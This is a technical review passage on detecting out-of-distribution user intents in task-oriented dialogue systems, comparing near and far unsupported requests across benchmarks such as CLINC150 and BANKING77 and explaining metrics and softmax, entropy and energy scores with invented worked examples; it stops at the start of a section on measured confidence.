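# Detecting Out-of-Distribution Intents in Task-Oriented Dialogue: Near and Far Cases

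## Intent detection and the two kinds of unfamiliar request

A task-oriented dialogue system is a program that does a limited set of jobs for people who type or speak to it in ordinary language. Examples include a bank's chat assistant and a voice assistant that sets timers and sends texts. Developers of such a system draw up a fixed list of intents. Each intent is one action or piece of information that a user might want, and has a label such as bill_balance. The developers collect example requests for each intent, train a classifier on these examples, and attach code to each label. The classifier then assigns each incoming request to an intent, and the code for that intent runs, for example to look up an amount or move money.

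Users cannot see the list of supported intents, and some of their requests fall outside it. These are called out-of-distribution (OOD) requests, and OOD intent detection is the task of identifying them before the system runs the wrong code. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with a personal finance assistant. A user asks for a balance and gets it. The user then asks for something the assistant does not support, but the classifier assigns the request to a supported intent and the assistant gives an unrelated reply. In a third exchange, the system recognises that no supported intent matches and gives a fallback reply.

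An ordinary classifier produces the unrelated reply because it can only choose among the labels in its training data, and "none of these" is not one of them. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) traces this to the closed-world assumption that requests after launch come from the same distribution as the training examples. The damage depends on what code the label triggers. An irrelevant balance is a nuisance, but *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (Xu, Kang and Lü, 2026) warns of incorrect actions with harmful consequences.

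Rejecting a supported request is also an error, but Larson and colleagues consider it the less serious one because a fallback reply prompts the user to try again or explains what the system can do. They give no measurements to support this judgement, which presumably holds only while false rejections are rare. Correct rejections also show developers what users want that the system lacks.

### From request to decision

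*Enhancing the Generalization for Intent Classification and Out-of-Domain Detection in SLU* (Shen, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) divides the task into predicting the intent of supported requests and rejecting unsupported ones. With K supported intents, Lang and colleagues write this as classification into K+1 classes, where class K+1 holds everything else. That class can contain any number of unrelated intents, and in their definition the training data has no examples of it.

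In this example, a bank assistant has three intents: bill_balance (how much a bill comes to), pay_bill and pin_change. *Are Pretrained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?* (2021) keeps these three among its supported intents and removes a fourth, bill_due, to use as an unfamiliar one. A user types "how much is my electricity bill". The figures below are invented, but the steps are the usual ones.

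An encoder, typically a pretrained language model such as BERT, turns the request into an embedding, a vector h of a few hundred numbers. A final layer then computes Wh + b, where W and b are learned weights, to produce one number per intent, called a logit. For example, the logits might be 4.0 for bill_balance, 1.5 for pay_bill and −1.0 for pin_change. The softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, which gives probabilities of 0.918, 0.075 and 0.006.

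The detector then needs a detection score s(x), a single number for request x that is higher when the request looks more in-scope. The simplest choice is the top probability, here 0.92; other detectors measure how far h lies from the embeddings of the training requests. Finally there is a threshold, written γ, which the developers set. Let it be 0.70. The decision rule is:

- if s(x) ≥ γ, output the intent with the highest probability;
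- if s(x) < γ, reject the request.

Since 0.92 is above 0.70, the assistant looks up the electricity bill. Another user asks "how are my sports teams doing", a request from the out-of-scope part of Larson and colleagues' dataset. The logits are low and close together (0.6, 0.2 and 0.4), so the top probability is only 0.40 and the assistant rejects the request. A third user asks "what day is my water bill due". The logits are 3.1, 1.6 and −1.2, and the top probability is 0.81, so the rule outputs bill_balance and the user gets an amount instead of a due date.

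Arora, Huang and He (2021) observe in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* that most detectors keep this rule and differ in how they compute s(x). A few rearrange it. Xu and colleagues first check each request with a separate small encoder and send it to the intent classifier only if it passes the check. They also reverse the score, so a high value means rejection.

### Near and far

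The sports question and the water bill question are both OOD for this assistant because neither intent is on its list, but they differ in subject. An unsupported request is near OOD if the supported intents cover its subject area, and far OOD if they do not. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) makes the same distinction with a banking example: for a system that supports only requests about transfers, "What is in my bank accounts?" is near OOD.

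Both definitions depend on a system's list of supported intents, so nobody can classify a request as near or far without knowing that list. Larson and colleagues' dataset has 150 supported intents, one of which is sending a text message, and its out-of-scope examples include "create a contact labeled mom". This request is near OOD for a system that sends texts but far OOD for the bank assistant. The water bill question would be far OOD for a system that books flights, and it becomes in-scope for the bank assistant once the developers add bill_due. A longer list covers more subjects, so it leaves fewer possible far requests and more near ones.

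Subject areas also have no natural size. If the bank's subject is "banking", a question about mortgage rates is near; if it is "household bills and PINs", the same question is far. Some researchers therefore use more than two bands. Arshinov, Boriskin and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAutoNLU*, a paper on a software library for training text classifiers, use four:

- close: intents removed from the same broad category as the supported ones;
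- mid: intents from other categories of the same dataset;
- far: requests from a different dataset on a different subject;
- very far: random strings of letters.

Only the close band is near OOD in the sense defined above.

Another approach defines near and far by how classifiers behave instead of by subject labels. *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* (2022) estimates the probability that an ensemble of classifiers will confuse the OOD data with each known class, and sorts pairs of datasets by a cut-off on that probability. It labels a pair "near & far" if some classes fall above the cut-off and others below it. This gives a numerical measure of nearness, but if near means "easy to confuse with a known class", the finding that detectors do worse on near requests is partly true by definition. Defining near by subject allows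 researchers to test whether near requests are harder to detect.

Two requests can be close in subject, wording or meaning. "Can I open a joint account" is close to the bank assistant's list in subject, though it shares almost no words with "how much is my electricity bill". "How much is my suitcase allowed to weigh" is close only in wording, because it opens with the same four words as the electricity question but has nothing to do with banking. "What do I owe the power company" is close in meaning, because it asks the same thing as the electricity question in almost entirely different words. The water bill question is difficult because it is close in all three ways. It concerns a bill, it says "my water bill", and it asks for a different fact about that bill from the one the supported intent supplies.

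Test sets often mix these kinds of closeness. In image recognition, the near sets in *OpenOOD* (2022) differ from the training pictures only in class, while the far sets also differ in general appearance. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) likewise describes far OOD as a difference in both labels and style. A detector that rejects such far examples may be responding to the style. The same may be true for text whenever the far requests come from another dataset, with its own sentence lengths and phrasing.

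The field's vocabulary is a further obstacle, because several communities named the task separately. The reference list of *DROID* (2025), a paper on "out-of-scope intent detection", includes titles on out-of-domain detection, open intent classification, open set networks and out-of-distribution examples. "Unknown intent" is also common. Most intent papers use these terms for the same task, but *Learning Discriminative Representations and Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Detection* (2022) distinguishes open set recognition, which permits the use of unknown-class examples for tuning, from open intent detection, which under its definition does not.

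"Out-of-domain" is the most confusing term. Shen and colleagues use it for any unsupported request, so they would call the water bill question "out-of-domain" even though it belongs to the banking domain. *Are Pretrained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?* avoids this conflict by calling near requests "in-domain but out-of-scope", or ID-OOS. Elsewhere, however, ID usually stands for "in-distribution", and reading it that way here makes the label contradictory.

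### New intents and new wording

A request can look unfamiliar and still be one the system should accept. "Whats the damage on the electric this month" probably resembles nothing in the bank's training data, but its intent is bill_balance and the assistant can answer it. Statisticians call this covariate shift, where the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes but the relation between input and correct label, p(y | x), does not. In semantic shift, requests belong to classes that were absent from training, such as bill_due, and the detector should reject them.

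Arora and colleagues make the distinction more precise for text. They assume that the features of a sentence divide into semantic features, which vary with the label, and background features, which do not. For the bank assistant, "electricity", "water" and "my" are background because they appear both in questions about the amount of a bill and in orders to pay one. "How much" is semantic. On this account, the background of "what day is my water bill due" is entirely familiar, and only two or three words make the request new. Real sentences rarely divide so cleanly, and Arora and colleagues grant that semantic and background shifts can happen together. They classify each case by the more prominent shift. Their example of semantic shift is a flight-booking system that receives a request for meal vouchers.

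Researchers disagree about whether a classifier should accept inputs that show covariate shift. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, finds that most work takes "out-of-distribution" to mean new labels, but that some researchers also want to reject covariate shift because classifiers make more mistakes under it. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) takes the majority view that a blurry picture of a dog should still be classified as a dog. This is clearly the right default for a dialogue system, since people phrase the same request in many ways and an assistant that only accepts stock phrases is of little use.

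This distinction is hard to maintain because a low score can come from either a new intent or a known intent in unfamiliar wording. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) examined seven image detectors and found that none could reject a large share of new classes without also rejecting a large share of altered pictures that the classifier had labelled correctly. In text, the test sets can also mix the two cases. Baran and colleagues, in *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks* (2023), train on seven categories of news and include in their near-OOD data a set of tweets on similar topics with quite different sentence constructions. Some of those tweets may well belong to a known category, in which case the benchmark penalizes a detector for correctly accepting them.

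### Measuring a detector

Five metrics recur in this literature, and ten invented scores are enough to show how each works. The threshold is again 0.70.

| Request | Type | s(x) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| pay my phone bill from checking | in-scope | 0.97 | accept |
| how much is my electricity bill | in-scope | 0.92 | accept |
| what day is my water bill due | near OOD | 0.81 | accept (error) |
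| I want a new pin | in-scope | 0.79 | accept |
| what do I owe the power company | in-scope | 0.76 | accept |
| cancel last night's payment to the gas company | near OOD | 0.74 | accept (error) |
| whats the damage on the electric this month | in-scope | 0.62 | reject (error) |
| can I open a joint account | near OOD | 0.55 | reject |
| how much is my suitcase allowed to weigh | far OOD | 0.45 | reject |
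| how are my sports teams doing | far OOD | 0.40 | reject |

OOD recall is the share of OOD requests that the detector rejects, here three of five, or 60%. OOD precision is the share of rejected requests that are OOD, here three of four, or 75%. Papers often combine the two into an F1 score, twice their product divided by their sum, which here is 0.67. None of these figures measures whether accepted requests went to the right intent, so papers report classification accuracy separately.

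Precision depends heavily on how common OOD requests are. Half the requests in the table are OOD. Suppose the same detector receives 1,000 requests, of which only 50 are OOD. It still rejects 60% of the OOD requests (30) and 20% of the supported ones (190). Recall stays at 60%, but precision falls to 14%.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen in-scope request scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD request, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table contains 25 pairs of an in-scope and an OOD request, and the in-scope request scores higher in 21 of them, for an AUROC of 0.84.

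A low AUROC is a problem only if the system should reject the test's OOD examples. Arora and colleagues trained a classifier to tell positive from negative film reviews, then used reviews of businesses as the OOD set. Softmax confidence separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.575, barely above chance. But the classifier was right on 94.4% of the business reviews, against 93.8% of the film reviews, so there was no reason to reject them. A score based on the probability a language model assigned to the text reached 0.987 on the same pair, and a system that acted on it would have refused thousands of inputs it could handle. When the OOD set was made up of new news categories, which the system should reject, softmax confidence did better than the language model, with an AUROC of 0.789 against 0.602.

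FPR95, the false positive rate at 95%, again uses a threshold, but a rule sets it. The threshold drops until the detector accepts at least 95% of in-scope requests, and FPR95 is the share of OOD requests that the detector also accepts at that threshold, so lower is better. With five in-scope requests, the detector must accept all five to reach 95%, which puts the threshold at 0.62. Two of the five OOD requests score above 0.62, so FPR95 is 40%.

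Liu and colleagues report this quantity as FAR@95. Arora and colleagues use nearly the same name, FAR95, for the reverse quantity, the share of in-scope inputs that the detector rejects when it catches 95% of the OOD ones. On the scores above, that would be 60%. The definitions differ because Arora and colleagues treat the OOD class as "positive", as does *OpenOOD v1.5*, so similarly named figures from different papers may not be comparable.

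All of these numbers pool near and far requests, which hides how much worse the detector in the table does on near ones. It has an AUROC of 0.73 and an FPR95 of 67% on the three near requests, compared with an AUROC of 1 and an FPR95 of zero on the two far ones. Replacing the water bill and gas company requests with two more questions about sport that score as low as the existing one would raise the overall AUROC from 0.84 to 1 with no change to the detector.

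## How near and far test sets are built and how large the gap is

To test a detector, researchers need requests known to be OOD. Some pay people to write new ones. Others remove a few intents from an existing dataset before training and use the requests with those intents as OOD examples. Either method can produce near or far cases, and a detector's score depends heavily on the mix of near and far cases in the test set.

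### CLINC150

Much of the later work uses CLINC150, the dataset that Larson and colleagues built. Its 22,500 in-scope requests cover 150 intents in ten domains: banking, credit cards, travel, work, home, kitchen and dining, auto and commute, utility, small talk, and "meta" requests about the assistant itself, such as changing its language. Crowd workers wrote 150 requests for each intent, split into 100 for training, 20 for validation and 30 for testing. Each worker's requests all went into the same set, because similar sentences by one person in both the training and test sets would make the test unrealistically easy.

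The dataset's 1,200 OOD requests came from two sources. Some were mistakes, where a worker tried to write a request for a supported intent but wrote one that matched none of the 150. The others were answers to prompts on topics the researchers found on Quora, Wikipedia and elsewhere, with at most four requests kept per prompt. Only about 69% of the requests written for these prompts were OOD, so someone who knew the whole intent list had to check each one. The test set has 1,000 of the OOD requests, and the training and validation sets have 100 each.

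The first results are now mainly of historical interest. Larson and colleagues found that a fine-tuned BERT with a threshold on softmax confidence classified 96.2% of in-scope requests correctly but detected only 52.3% of OOD requests. A support vector machine using word counts and the same kind of threshold detected 18.0%. The highest OOD recall in the paper was 66.0%, from the Rasa toolkit with 250 OOD examples in its training data.

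The threshold may explain part of BERT's low recall. Larson and colleagues chose the value with the best validation score across all intents, counting OOD as one more intent. The validation set had 3,000 in-scope requests and 100 OOD ones, so OOD recall had little influence on the choice.

Newer encoders score much higher on the same data. *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues, 2021) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a successor to BERT with more pretraining, and again used softmax confidence. The AUROC was 0.971 and the FPR95 was 12.5%, so a threshold that accepts 95% of in-scope requests also accepts one OOD request in eight.

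### The same detectors on near and far requests

These scores might not hold for unsupported requests from a system's own subject area. To find out, Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues built two test sets that separate near requests from far ones (*Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, 2022).

CLINC-Single-Domain-OOS treats the banking and credit card domains of CLINC150 as separate systems. Each domain has 15 intents, of which ten are kept and five are held out. The five were chosen for their resemblance to some of the ten. In banking, the held-out intents are balance, bill_due, min_payment, freeze_account and transfer, while the kept intents include bill_balance, pay_bill and account_blocked. In credit cards, improve_credit_score is held out and credit_score is kept.

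BANKING77-OOS is built from BANKING77, a dataset of customer service questions to a bank, sorted into 77 fine-grained intents. It keeps 50 intents and holds out the other 27, chosen at random. Because all 77 concern banking, the held-out requests are near OOD even with a random split.

The far requests in both test sets are CLINC150's 1,000 OOD test requests. Each CLINC domain has 500 in-scope and 350 near test requests, and BANKING77-OOS has 2,000 in-scope and 1,080 near ones.

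Zhang and colleagues compared five pretrained encoders: BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT, ELECTRA and ToD-BERT, the last of which had extra pretraining on task-oriented dialogues. They fine-tuned each on only five or ten requests per intent, known as the 5-shot and 10-shot settings, so the 5-shot banking system learned from 50 requests in all. The detection score was softmax confidence. They set the threshold on a development set, at the value that gave the highest sum of in-scope accuracy and OOD recall, and did this separately for near and far requests. RoBERTa was the best encoder overall, with these results in percent:

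| Test set | Examples per intent | In-scope accuracy, near / far | OOD recall, near / far | OOD precision, near / far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 5 | 83.8 / 83.8 | 78.4 / 97.0 | 78.6 / 92.9 |
| Credit cards | 5 | 64.5 / 81.2 | 86.8 / 96.7 | 63.3 / 91.4 |
| BANKING77-OOS | 5 | 43.0 / 62.1 | 83.1 / 93.9 | 46.3 / 68.7 |
| Banking | 10 | 76.6 / 89.2 | 86.4 / 95.6 | 72.7 / 95.4 |
| Credit cards | 10 | 81.0 / 87.5 | 83.9 / 94.6 | 75.8 / 94.0 |
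| BANKING77-OOS | 10 | 59.7 / 70.3 | 79.1 / 94.0 | 55.8 / 73.3 |

The 5-shot banking result is the easiest to interpret because in-scope accuracy is the same in the near and far tests. This suggests that both tests used the same model and threshold, so the difference in recall comes from the requests. The system accepted 3% of far requests and about 22% of near ones.

Elsewhere in the table the thresholds differ, and recall alone understates the problem. On credit cards, near recall was 86.8%, but in-scope accuracy fell from 81.2% to 64.5%, because a threshold strict enough to catch near requests also rejects many supported ones. Judging by the 5-shot figures for BANKING77-OOS, the detector rejected roughly half of the 2,000 supported requests in the near test. Two other encoders, ALBERT and ELECTRA, had slightly higher recall on near banking requests than on far ones in the 5-shot setting,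 while losing 9 to 11 points of in-scope accuracy.

Using only the cases where in-scope accuracy is identical gives a fairer estimate of the gap. Five encoders, three test sets and two training sizes give thirty comparisons, and in-scope accuracy matches to the decimal in eleven of them. In all eleven, near recall is 8 to 19 points lower than far recall.

For 5-shot banking, precision is 78.6% on near requests and 92.9% on far ones, but almost all of this difference comes from the sizes of the test sets, which contain 350 near requests and 1,000 far ones. The figures imply that the detector wrongly rejected about 75 in-scope requests in each test, and correctly rejected about 274 near requests and 970 far ones. With 1,000 near requests and the same recall, precision would have been about 91%. The near and far sets in BANKING77-OOS are almost equal in size, so size does not explain the drop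 in precision there from 68.7% to 46.3%. That drop reflects the many in-scope requests that the stricter threshold rejected.

The near results are also optimistic because the development set contained near requests from the same held-out intents as the test set, which a developer choosing a threshold before launch would rarely have. However, Zhang and colleagues picked the held-out CLINC intents to be confusing, so a bank whose customers mostly ask for less similar things would see a smaller gap. Shared vocabulary does not seem to be the main cause of the confusions, since most remained when the keywords common to paired intents were masked.

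### Ten domains against one

Zhang and colleagues treat CLINC150's OOD requests as far. Larson and colleagues, who collected the requests, describe them as "often similar in topic to in-scope queries" and present this as an advantage over earlier test sets. Both descriptions can be true because the two groups compare the requests with different lists of intents.

Larson and colleagues compare the requests with all 150 intents. The ten domains cover much of everyday life, so a request on almost any household subject is related to at least one intent. The workers' mistakes are probably the closest, since each was an attempt at a supported intent. Zhang and colleagues compare the requests with one domain at a time. They read 100 of them and found four related to banking and none related to credit cards. The sample is small, but the true share for banking is unlikely to be much above 10%.

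The errors Podolskiy and colleagues found on the full dataset fit this explanation. Their RoBERTa detector accepted "read my friend's text message" because the list includes an intent for sending texts.

In *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023) directly measured the effect of the number of intents. They trained RoBERTa on subsets of CLINC150's intents, with ten examples per intent, and kept the OOD requests fixed. Going from 3 intents to 20 reduced the distance between an OOD request and the centre of the nearest intent by 20%. With all 150 intents, the average distance between in-scope and OOD requests was 37% lower. Detection also got worse as the number of intents grew. Some of this is geometric, since each added centre could lie close to an OOD request, but the same is true of a real assistant whose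 developers keep adding intents.

### Holding out intents at random

Many papers hold out random intents as OOD instead of writing OOD requests or hand-picking pairs. In *A Closer Look at Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Intent Detection*, Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2022) train on a random 25%, 50% or 75% of a dataset's intents and use the rest as OOD. They do this for CLINC150, BANKING77 and a set of programming questions in 20 classes. In the 25% setting, CLINC150 has about 38 known intents and 112 unknown ones.

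The protocol is easy to apply to any labelled dataset, but it does not control how close the held-out intents are to the known ones. On CLINC150, almost every held-out intent will share a domain with at least one known intent, even in the 25% setting, so by domain label nearly all of them are near. The domains are broad, however. Banking includes both ordering checks and reporting fraud, which are not easily confused. A bill_due request is hard to reject when bill_balance is among the known intents. Any given intent of this kind is known in about a quarter of random draws in the 25% setting and three quarters in the 75% setting. The share of easily confused requests therefore varies with the setting and the draw, and the overall score does not show that share.

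The luck of the split affects results on SNIPS, a voice assistant dataset with only seven intents. When Podolskiy and colleagues averaged over random splits, RoBERTa's softmax confidence had a mean FPR95 of 18.2% with a standard deviation of 9.1 points. They attribute this spread to related intents landing on opposite sides of the split. For example, performance drops sharply when the system is trained on SearchScreeningEvent (finding film showings) and SearchCreativeWork (finding a film, book or similar work) is held out.

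Zhan and colleagues also put all 1,200 of CLINC150's own OOD requests into the same test set. If the test uses every test request of the held-out intents, the share of OOD examples that are CLINC150's own rises with the number of known intents, from about 26% when 25% of intents are known to 51% when 75% are known.

The share of OOD requests also changes, from about 80% of the test set in the 25% setting to 41% in the 75% setting, and this affects the F1 score. A program that rejected every request would get an OOD F1 of about 0.89 in the 25% setting and 0.58 in the 75% setting. In a pilot study with five training examples per intent, Zhan and colleagues tested ADB, a method that learns a boundary around each intent. ADB scored 0.863 in the 25% setting, which is worse than rejecting every request. Its score of 0.731 in the 75% setting is lower but represents much better detection, because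 rejecting every request would score only 0.58 there. Zhan and colleagues also concluded from the pilot that overall accuracy can look moderate while the system rejects most of what users say.

Another convention defines closeness by dataset. In *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026), near OOD means held-out classes from the same dataset and far OOD means requests from other datasets. Near and in-scope examples then share a style, but a travel question counts as near to a banking intent if both come from CLINC150. The paper tests a detector that tracks how a network's internal representation of a text changes from layer to layer. The paper reports that near cases are substantially harder and presents CLINC150 as a failure case, because the detector's features are too coarse to separate the dataset's intents.

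### Finer scales of closeness

Some experiments grade test sets on a scale from near to far instead of using two categories. *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks* uses news headlines rather than intents, but it is useful here because it covers several levels of that scale and reports the length of the texts. The researchers trained RoBERTa on headlines of about ten words from seven news categories and tested eight detection scores. The table shows the AUROC of softmax confidence and of a score based on the distance to the nearest training examples, which was the best of the eight on every set in the table.

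| OOD set | Band | Average words | Softmax confidence | Nearest examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| other news categories | near | 10 | 0.742 | 0.801 |
| tweets on similar topics | near | 30 | 0.748 | 0.929 |
| sentences from film reviews (SST-2) | far | 10 | 0.842 | 0.964 |
| business reviews (Yelp) | far | 133 | 0.953 | 0.995 |
| full film reviews (IMDB) | far | 231 | 0.966 | 0.998 |
| texts in other languages | distinct | 19 | 0.951 | 0.996 |
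| random words from the training categories | none | 10 | 0.590 | 0.676 |

Both closeness to the training data and text length affect these results. Full film reviews are more than twenty times as long as the training headlines, and softmax confidence separates them from the headlines far better than it separates single review sentences. The researchers suspect that these sentences are the hardest far set because they are short. Among ten-word texts, the difference in AUROC between near and far is 0.10 for softmax confidence, less than half the difference between the news categories and the full reviews. Far test sets from another dataset may therefore exaggerate the gap when their texts also differ in length.

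A near-to-far scale based on topic does not cover the last row, whose "headlines" are strings of words drawn at random from one of the known categories. A person would reject them at once, yet both scores do worse on them than on any other set, which suggests that the classifier relies mostly on which words occur and little on their order.

Mullick, Purkayastha and colleagues (2025), in *IDALC*, vary closeness with real intents. They hold out two of the seven SNIPS intents in three different ways:

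- Type 1: each held-out intent resembles a known one. PlayMusic is unknown while AddToPlaylist is known, and SearchCreativeWork is unknown while SearchScreeningEvent is known.
- Type 2: the held-out intents, GetWeather and RateBook, resemble neither each other nor any known intent.
- Type 3: the held-out intents, SearchScreeningEvent and SearchCreativeWork, resemble each other but no known intent.

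Eight of the nine comparison methods had higher accuracy on Type 2 than on Type 1. The gap was widest for a fine-tuned language model, which scored 84.0% on Type 1 and 97.1% on Type 2. Some methods did best on Type 3 and others did worst on it. These figures measure accuracy over known and unknown intents together, so they are only indirect evidence about OOD recall. Mullick and colleagues' own system scored 98.6% on Type 1 and 98.8% on Type 2, but it has people label some of the unfamiliar requests and then retrains on them, which turns unknown intents into known ones.

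### Written requests against held-out intents

In *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection*, Gangal, Arora and colleagues (2019) argue that held-out intents are an artificial test and that requests written to be OOD are harder. They collected about 4,590 such requests, called ROSTD, for an existing dataset about alarms, reminders and weather. Annotators saw examples of every supported intent and wrote sensible English sentences that fitted none of them. Two other people checked each sentence, and a third settled disagreements. About a third of the sentences are underspecified questions, and 28% are requests for opinions, such as "What color goes well with navy blue?"

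Softmax confidence from an LSTM, an older type of neural network, had an AUROC of 0.708 on ROSTD and 0.935 on held-out SNIPS intents. This appears to contradict the idea that requests resembling known intents are hard to detect, since few ROSTD requests concern alarms or weather.

The order of the two test sets depends on the detector, however. The same experiments also scored each request by its probability under a language model trained on in-scope requests. This detector had an AUROC of 0.954 on ROSTD and only 0.817 on SNIPS, the opposite order. Adjusting the confidence score for unequal numbers of training examples per intent raised the LSTM's AUROC on ROSTD to 0.958, so much of the LSTM's difficulty came from the imbalance between intents.

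Later results also reverse the order, with higher scores on ROSTD than on SNIPS. Podolskiy and colleagues measured 0.993 on ROSTD and 0.953 on held-out SNIPS intents for RoBERTa with softmax confidence. Even a classifier that only counts words reached 0.942 on ROSTD and 0.924 on SNIPS in their experiments. In the 5-shot setting, Talur and colleagues found 0.921 on ROSTD and 0.893 on SNIPS for RoBERTa.

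None of these comparisons isolates the effect of how the requests were obtained, because ROSTD and SNIPS also differ in their known intents and amount of training data. Written requests, such as those in CLINC150, can be near or far, depending on the instructions and the intent list.

### Disputed labels

A near test set needs clear boundaries between its intents. If a request labelled OOD actually fits a supported intent, a detector that correctly accepts it is marked wrong. Podolskiy and colleagues found that mislabelled requests caused their detector's most prominent errors on CLINC150. One was a request for today's weather forecast, which was labelled OOD even though weather is a supported intent.

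BANKING77 has a larger problem. Ying and Thomas (2022), in *Label Errors in BANKING77*, used two automatic methods to search its 10,003 training requests for possible label errors. The first flagged 965 requests whose labels conflicted with a trained classifier's predictions. The second flagged 590 requests from pairs with very similar embeddings but different labels. Together, the methods flagged 1,428 distinct requests, or 14% of the training set.

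Ying and Thomas had not verified these suspected errors by hand. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller used the classifier-based method on ten other datasets in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, and human reviewers confirmed that 51% of the labels it flagged were wrong. At that rate, about 490 of the 965 would be real errors, or 5% of the training data, though the rate may differ for banking questions. Ying and Thomas also found that a classifier's accuracy rose from 88.2% to 92.4% when they removed the flagged requests from both the training and evaluation data. This is weak evidence of label errors, because removing difficult examples from the evaluation data would raise accuracy even if every label were correct.

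Some intents in BANKING77 overlap. "How long will it take for me to get my card?" is labeled card_arrival, while "Can you tell me how long it takes for a new card to come?" is labeled card_delivery_estimate. In BANKING77-OOS, Zhang and colleagues held out card_delivery_estimate and kept card_arrival. A detector that assigns the second question to card_arrival is therefore marked wrong, although the customer would probably get a useful answer.

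Some of the low near scores on BANKING77-OOS may come from pairs like this one. This problem is less likely to affect the 5-shot banking comparison from CLINC150, because its close pairs, such as bill_due and bill_balance, represent different requests.

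## Scores taken from the classifier's confidence

The gap Zhang and colleagues found between near and far requests is in softmax confidence. That score requires only the classifier's logits, as do the three common alternatives: temperature scaling, entropy and the energy score.

### Four scores from the same logits

Write z₁ to z_K for the logits of the K supported intents. Softmax confidence is the largest of the probabilities

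p_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)].

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a constant T before the softmax. A T above 1 flattens the probabilities. The top intent stays the same, but T can change which of two requests has the higher confidence, and a detector depends on that order. At T = 1, the confidence of a clear prediction depends mostly on the gap between the top logit and the next-highest logits. At very large T, the top probability is approximately (1/K) × [1 + (z_max − z̄)/T], where K is the number of intents and z̄ is the average logit, so requests rank by how far the top logit exceeds the average.

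Entropy takes in the whole set of probabilities:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_K log p_K).

The entropy H is zero when one intent has all the probability and log K when all K intents are equally likely, so the detection score is −H. Probabilities of (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) give the same softmax confidence, but their entropies are 0.67 and 0.95. Entropy therefore distinguishes a request whose probability is split between two intents from one whose probability is spread over many.

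The energy score omits the division and keeps the overall height of the logits:

energy score = log [exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)].

This "log-sum-exp" is close to the largest logit when that logit is much larger than the rest. Physicists put a minus sign in front, so that low energy means a good fit, and *ZeroPoint* (Marín, 2026) follows that convention. This report omits the minus sign so that a higher score means more in-scope.

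Suppose another version of the bank assistant produces these invented logits for bill_balance, pay_bill and pin_change:

| Request | Logits | Softmax confidence | Confidence at T = 10 | Entropy | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| how much is my electricity bill (in-scope) | 5.2, 0.9, 0.4 | 0.98 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 5.2 |
| what day is my water bill due (near OOD) | 5.0, 1.0, 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 5.0 |
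| how are my sports teams doing (far OOD) | 1.2, 1.0, 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 1.09 | 2.1 |

A threshold of 0.7 on softmax confidence rejects only the sports question. Changing the score doesn't help much, because every column is computed from the logits, which are nearly the same for the first two requests. An energy threshold of 5.1 would reject the water bill question, but it would also reject any supported request that scored slightly lower than the electricity one.

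The scores differ in how they treat the logits of the other intents. Let r be the sum of exp(z_j − z_max) over all intents except the top one. The logarithm of softmax confidence is then −log(1 + r), while the energy score is z_max + log(1 + r). For a given top logit, a higher second-highest logit therefore lowers softmax confidence but raises the energy score. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) notes this difference in sign and finds that neither sign is best for every image classifier. Softmax confidence had the lowest FPR95 on one network, the energy score on another, and the top logit alone on a third.

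For intents, the gain from using energy instead of softmax confidence depends on the encoder. With RoBERTa and five examples per intent, Talur and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.950 for energy and 0.941 for softmax confidence on CLINC150. The figures were 0.939 and 0.921 on ROSTD, and 0.889 and 0.893 on held-out SNIPS intents, where softmax confidence was slightly better. Only the CLINC150 difference is large compared with the variation between runs.

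Older networks benefit more from changing the score. For Gangal and colleagues' LSTM, a temperature of 1,000 raised the AUROC on ROSTD from 0.708 to 0.769, and using entropy as the score also gave 0.769. On SNIPS, where softmax confidence already worked well, temperature raised the AUROC only from 0.935 to 0.943.

### Why confidence is high when no intent fits

Softmax compares intents with one another. Subtracting 4 from every logit of the electricity question gives 1.2, −3.1 and −3.6 but leaves its softmax confidence at 0.98, because the common factor cancels in the division. Marín bases an argument on this cancellation. Three equally bad intents each get a third of the probability, just as three equally good ones do. If one bad intent is somewhat less bad than the others, it gets most of the probability, because probabilities grow exponentially with differences between logits.

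The subtraction lowers the energy score from 5.2 to 1.2 but does not change cross-entropy, the usual training loss. For a training request with correct intent y, the loss is −log p_y, and the subtraction leaves p_y the same. Training therefore determines only the differences between logits. Marín concludes that energy works only to the extent that training happens to give familiar requests higher logits, which the loss does not require.

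Cross-entropy also pushes confidence towards 1. The loss is 0.105 when the correct intent has probability 0.9 and 0.010 at 0.99, and it reaches zero only at 1, which no finite logits can produce. Once the classifier gets its training requests right, training can reduce the loss further by scaling up all the logits. Doubling the final layer's weights in the example cuts the loss on the electricity question from 0.022 to 0.0003. It also raises confidence on the water bill question from 0.97 to 0.9995, while the sports question only reaches 0.47. The training data contain no requests that fall outside the known intents, so the loss does not penalise high confidence on the water bill question.

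### Measured confidence on near and far requests

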